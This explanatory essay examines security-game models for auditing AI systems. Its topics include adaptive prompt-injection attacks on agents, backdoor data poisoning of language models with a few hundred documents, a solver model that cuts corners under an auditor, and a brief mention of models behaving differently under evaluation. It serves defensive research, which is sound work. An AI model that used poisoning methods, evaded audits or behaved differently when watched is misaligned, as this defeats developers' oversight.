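A single successful attack refutes the claim that a defence stops all attacks, and a high success rate shows that the defence is weak against at least one real opponent. An evaluator learns much less from failed attacks. If an attack fails in all of 80 independent trials, she can be 95% confident that its success rate in similar trials is below 4%, but this bound applies only to that attack. On the same benchmark, the fixed template had a success rate of 0% against GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search had a success rate of 75%.

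Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack still gives some reassurance if the attacker was strong, knew the defense's design and had a large budget. That reassurance is hard to quantify because nobody has a list of all possible attacks from which to draw a fair sample.

A proof needs a defined set of attacks, as in the example with two pixels. For language, a useful set is hard to define by distance, because an attacker can rewrite an entire message and keep its purpose. Some designers instead restrict what the system can do. In "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, an agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions planted in that text cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were certain to fail in most of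 the chosen scenarios. This restriction also makes the agent less useful, because it can't handle tasks in which the right next step depends on the contents of an email or web page.

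## Modelling proposals: security games for auditing, evaluating and deploying AI systems

Nobody can run attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues against every use of a language model, or have people read all of its training data. Developers have to decide where to use a limited number of checks, and an attacker may look for the places they leave unchecked. Kim and colleagues propose using a security game to decide where to check.

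Their paper appeared in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems. It is a research agenda and contains no experiments. The table sets out the three games the paper describes.

| | Auditing data and feedback | Assigning reviewers | Assigning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | A developer with few auditors | An auditing organisation | A company that offers several models |
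| Attacker | Someone who corrupts data, such as a dishonest annotator | Someone who exploits lightly reviewed areas, or plain uncertainty about where failures lie | Malicious users, or worst-case failures |
| Targets | Pieces of training data | Domains such as coding, medicine and law | Tasks or whole domains |
| Resources | Human checks and weaker models | Human experts and weaker models | Capacity of models that differ in skill and cost |
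| Payoffs | How far the corrupted data misaligns the model | Expected harm from undetected failures | Harm when a task goes wrong |
| What the attacker observes | Parts of the policy, such as whose work auditors tend to recheck | Which domains get little review | Which tasks go to weaker models |

Kim and colleagues want data auditors to randomise their checks and focus on the examples that influence the model most. For review, the game only determines which domains to examine, and reviewers then search for failures using the usual methods, such as jailbreaking. The attackers they consider are mostly people, and they avoid attributing agency to the AI model itself.

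### One reviewer, three domains

Suppose an auditor has enough review effort to check one domain fully. An undetected failure does harm of 10 in medicine, 5 in law and 2 in coding. If review always finds the failure, the equalising procedure from the theory of known games gives audit probabilities of 2/3 for medicine, 1/3 for law and 0 for coding. An attacker who knows these probabilities can expect to do harm of 3.33 by attacking medicine or law and 2 by attacking coding, so the auditor's worst-case expected loss is 3.33.

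Real reviewers miss some failures. If they find a failure in an audited domain with probability $d$, a domain with harm $h$ and audit probability $c$ has an expected loss of $h(1-dc)$.

| Detection rate | Best audit probabilities (medicine, law, coding) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1, 0, 0 | 5.00 |
| 30% | 1, 0, 0 | 7.00 |

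At 50%, the auditor should put all her effort into medicine. If she wrongly believes her reviewers catch everything, she will keep the schedule from the top row and lose 6.67.

Hiring a second reviewer may not help. If both detect 50% of failures and miss the same ones, the loss stays at 5, because the first reviewer already covers medicine every time. If they miss different ones, the second can toss a coin to choose between medicine and law, which lowers the loss to 3.75. Language models used as reviewers could well share blind spots, so an auditor probably needs to measure what her reviewers miss before she solves the game. Kim and colleagues list this as an open problem, since people, weaker models and automated tests make different errors.

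### How little poison is enough

The case for auditing training data depends on whether attackers can do damage with a few bad examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained the trigger followed by gibberish.

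With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack did not work. The largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. The result was similar in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

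These attackers fit the corruption-budget model better than one in which they control a fixed share of the data. But Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, and did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive later safety training. Kim and colleagues write that such effects can persist, while Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive.

A random audit of the largest training set would draw from about 155 million documents if every document were as long as the average poisoned one.

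| Documents checked at random | Chance of finding at least one of 250 | Poisoned documents left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 250 |
| 1.5 million (1%) | 92% | 247 |
| 93 million (60%) | Almost 100% | 100 |

To get back to 100 poisoned documents, the auditor would have to check 60% of all documents, and an attacker who expected this could plant 625 instead of 250. Random checks of web text are therefore useful mainly if finding one poisoned document helps the auditor find the rest. It might in this kind of attack, because all the poisoned documents contain the trigger.

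The auditor has one advantage over an airport guard because she can look for an attack after it happens, while the guard has to be at the right gate when the attacker arrives. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses the poisoned samples first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards, and Kim and colleagues make a similar point about feedback. The defender can still lead in a Stackelberg game, because she can fix her auditing policy before the attacker acts and carry out the audits once the data are in.

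### Annotators with their own aims

Developers also train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator can exaggerate their preferences to pull the model towards their own taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to combine judgements so that annotators gain nothing by exaggerating.

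One of their examples has two annotators and two qualities, which we can call brevity and warmth. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, and answer b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The first annotator values only brevity and the second only warmth, so honest reports give a total of 1 for a and 0.75 for b, and the model learns to give a. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity, the total for a falls to 0.5 while b stays at 0.75, and the model learns to give b. His payoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0.

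Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single such annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. However, in the worst case with $k$ annotators, any method under which nobody ever gains by lying achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total.

Their compromise uses medians. If five annotators put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on some quality, and the last one reports 100 instead, the mean jumps from 4 to 22 but the median stays at 3. They combine the median with cautious estimates of each annotator's weights. If the model can adjust each quality independently of the others, the possible gain from lying shrinks as annotators judge more examples. The model also approaches the best possible result as the numbers of annotators and examples grow, provided the examples cover enough of what the model might do.

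Taking the median of annotators' judgements requires no auditors and no guess about who is lying. But its guarantee assumes that annotators lie separately, and three colluding annotators out of five could move the median wherever they liked. Kim and colleagues list collusion as a difficulty for auditing too. For large groups of annotators who don't know each other, changing how the developer combines their judgements may well be cheaper than checking them.

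### Punishment, and who keeps auditing

In 2013 Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues introduced audit games, which extend security games by letting the defender choose a punishment as well as a schedule. Suppose an annotator gains 1 from a false label that gets through and loses $P$ if an auditor catches it. Lying doesn't pay if the audit probability $c$ satisfies

$$1-c\;\le\;cP,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+P}.$$

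With $P=1$ the auditor has to check half of all labels, and with $P=9$ only a tenth. But a crowd worker can lose little more than an account and some unpaid wages. Someone who anonymously posts a poisoned web page has nothing to lose, so audits can't deter them and help only by finding the poisoned data.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an auditor facing many people, such as applicants for a benefit who may misstate their savings. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each kind of claim. Das and colleagues assume the applicants then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her, rather than following the usual convention that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. They give a fast algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best policy, and a learning version whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$ when the auditor doesn't know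 the mix of applicants. They also prove that higher penalties never hurt an auditor who commits in this way.

Without commitment, higher penalties may achieve nothing. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model two language models, a solver that may cut corners and an auditor that may check its work. Training rewards both. Let $\Omega$ be the solver's gain from cutting corners and $D$ the reward it loses if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns $r_c$ for a catch, pays $r_a$ for every audit, and pays a further $r_f$ if the work was fine. In the mixed equilibrium,

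$$\Pr(\text{audit})=\frac{\Omega}{D},\qquad \Pr(\text{solver behaves})=\frac{r_c-r_a}{r_c+r_f}.$$

With $\Omega=1$, $D=4$, $r_c=5$ and $r_a=r_f=1$, the auditor checks 25% of the work and the solver behaves 67% of the time. Doubling the penalty $D$ halves the auditing to 12.5% but doesn't change how often the solver behaves.

An auditor who could commit to checking slightly more than 25% would make good behaviour the solver's best response every time. She would then never catch anything, and if her pay depended on catches, she would want to stop checking. A security-game schedule therefore needs somebody who will keep paying for audits that find nothing.

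Agarwal and colleagues instead change the rewards during training, using a bandit algorithm to choose among eight sets. A 7-billion-parameter solver writes a program or abstains, and an auditor writes a test that it expects the program to fail. The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while fixed rewards left it at about 60%. On a separate benchmark the share was 57%, compared with 84% under one of the fixed rewards, but the solver abstained much more and solved fewer problems. Each figure comes from a single training run.

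This seems to be the closest work yet to an implementation, but its auditor only decides whether to check one solver's work, not where to look. Other papers from 2026 cover different parts of the agenda. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor who must add noise to her statistics to protect people's privacy. She divides a limited privacy budget among the statistics, knowing that the developer under audit will respond to her choice. In the experiments of *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), language-model agents had to support their reports with checkable claims, and randomly checking a few claims kept safety outcomes comparable to those under full audits. The main effect came from having checkable claims at all, and there was no sharp threshold in the amount of auditing.

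*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) notes that audit games usually have a single round. It offers a simulation in which the audited party knows the audit policy and can adjust its reports over time. This simulation would be well suited to testing whether a randomised audit schedule beats a fixed one.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which averages the changes. The server can't audit the data because it never receives them.

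Suppose nine honest participants each send a change of +1 and an attacker sends −20. The average is −1.1, so the model moves the wrong way. If the server limits every change to between −2 and +2, the average is +0.7. An attacker who knows the limit will send −2, and if he controls three of the ten participants, he can lower the average to +0.1. A tighter limit would reduce his influence further, but would also slow honest learning when large changes are needed.

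Here the server is the leader, because it chooses a rule and attackers adapt to that rule. Tulane University's *Learning to Secure Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, a project led by Zizhan Zheng, studies this as a Stackelberg Markov game in which the two sides observe different things. The researchers build a simulation from public data and train attackers in it by reinforcement learning. They then use meta-learning to train the defence against these attackers, so that it can adapt quickly to the attack it actually meets.

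The theory fits this case better than Kim and colleagues' three games, because the server's rule is a real commitment and the server can measure the damage as lost accuracy if it has some clean test data. But the defence has trained only against attackers that the simulation produced, so success in such experiments would be similar to the evidence for KataGo's defended versions before somebody trained a new adversary against them.

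### Harms and targets that nobody has listed

Like the two-target schedule, the three-domain schedule fails if the defender underestimates the harm from a failure at one target. If a failure in coding actually causes harm of 8, the auditor's worst-case loss is 8. She will not find the error in her records, because the schedule never sends a reviewer to coding. For training data, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating harm with influence functions, which approximate how much each example changed the model, but they expect noise and shifting data to make this difficult.

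Another problem is that the auditor can make her guarantee look better just by defining the targets more broadly. Los Angeles airport has a known set of terminals, but "medicine" is a label that the auditor chose. If it covers ten kinds of question, and each kind needs its own review and could do harm of 10, one unit of effort leaves a worst-case loss of 9 instead of 3.33.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who repeatedly tests and repairs a system. They prove that the defender eventually blocks every attack in a finite set if the chance of discovering each unblocked attack stays above some positive minimum, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the set keeps growing, for instance because models accept longer conversations, the defender can eventually block any given attack and still face some unblocked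 attack at every moment.

Repairs that each close a whole family of attacks can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks and each round of testing tries one at random. Fixing them one at a time takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 families of equal size and each repair closes a whole family, the average falls to about 520.

Majumdar and Chavan also model the attacker's decision to search at all. Let $m$ be the rate at which the defender finds holes first and $\mu$ the rate at which she repairs those that the attacker has exploited. He gives up if

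$$m\,\mu\;\ge\;\frac{v\,r}{c_A},$$

where $v$ is his gain per day from a working attack, $r$ how fast a unit of effort finds one, and $c_A$ the price of that effort. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.4 and the defender takes five days on average to find a hole and two to repair an exploited one. Then $m\mu=0.2\times0.5=0.1$, and the attacker gets in first half the time. Working twice as fast at both would deter him, though this may cost more than the attacks do. The model needs no list of targets, but it does need to know what attacks are worth to him, which may be just as hard to estimate.

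### Attackers who can simply try again

Kim and colleagues do not discuss a difficulty with their third use. Suppose a company has a strong model that resists every attack and a weak one that resists none. The strong model can handle 40% of requests. Coding makes up 20% of requests and drafting 80%, and a successful attack causes 10 units of harm in coding and 4 in drafting.

If an attacker gets one attempt, the company does best to send a randomly chosen 73% of coding requests and 32% of drafting requests to the strong model, which limits the expected harm from an attack to 2.73. But an attacker who can resend a coding request ten times has a 96% chance of reaching the weak model at least once. The company would then do better to send all coding requests to the strong model and accept harm of 4 in drafting.

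Randomising works at an airport because a failed attacker rarely gets a second try. A company could partly recreate this limit on attempts by assigning each user to one model for a long time or by banning users after failed attacks, if it can stop them from opening new accounts.

### Accidents

Many failures of AI systems are accidental. Kim and colleagues use the "attacker" to represent these too, but an accident doesn't move to another domain when the auditor changes her schedule. Suppose that 10% of accidental failures happen in medicine, 60% in law and 30% in coding, and that review always finds them.

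| Schedule | Average harm per accident | Harm from an attacker who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2.93 | 3.33 |
| Always law | 1.60 | 10.00 |

Always reviewing law is the better of these two schedules if attackers cause fewer than one in six failures. An auditor who has good records of accidents and little reason to fear attackers should therefore review the area where that prevents the most harm on average. The minimax schedule makes more sense for severe failures that are too rare to have left records, and Kim and colleagues want reviewers to concentrate on those.

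Records also go out of date when the developer releases a new model. An auditor could then start from scratch with EXP3. If she can assess the harm of every failure she catches and never misses one in the domain she reviews, the bound guarantees her a result within about 1.5 of the minimax value after 1,000 reviews. After 100 reviews, it guarantees only a result within 4.8, which is worse than what she would be guaranteed by always reviewing medicine if the old harms still held. If reviews are expensive and a new model comes out every few months, she may never collect enough data for the guarantee to be useful. She could carry over what she learned from the last model, but then she has to assume that the new one fails in similar places.

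### What the attacker can see

Attackers will rarely see a whole audit policy, but Kim and colleagues consider it conservative to plan as if attackers can see all of it. This is correct in the three-domain example, because the game is zero-sum and 3.33 is its minimax value.

The argument fails for audits that work by deterrence. With a penalty of $P=9$, checking just over 10% of labels stops lying by every rational annotator who knows the audit rate. An annotator who thinks that nobody checks will still lie, and nearly 90% of his false labels will get through. Assuming that he knows the audit rate is therefore optimistic, so the auditor should publish it. This matters for the proposal because Kim and colleagues present oversight as "strategic deterrence".

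The assumption is also not conservative about an attacker who sees more than the odds. If he can tell whether the reviewer is covering law or medicine today, he attacks the other, and the randomised schedule loses 6.67 on average, compared with 5 for always reviewing medicine.

Such leaks are plausible. Annotators may learn to recognise the test items that auditors mix into their work, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that some models behave differently under evaluation than in use. An auditor who suspects this should make her checks look like ordinary work before she refines how often to run them.
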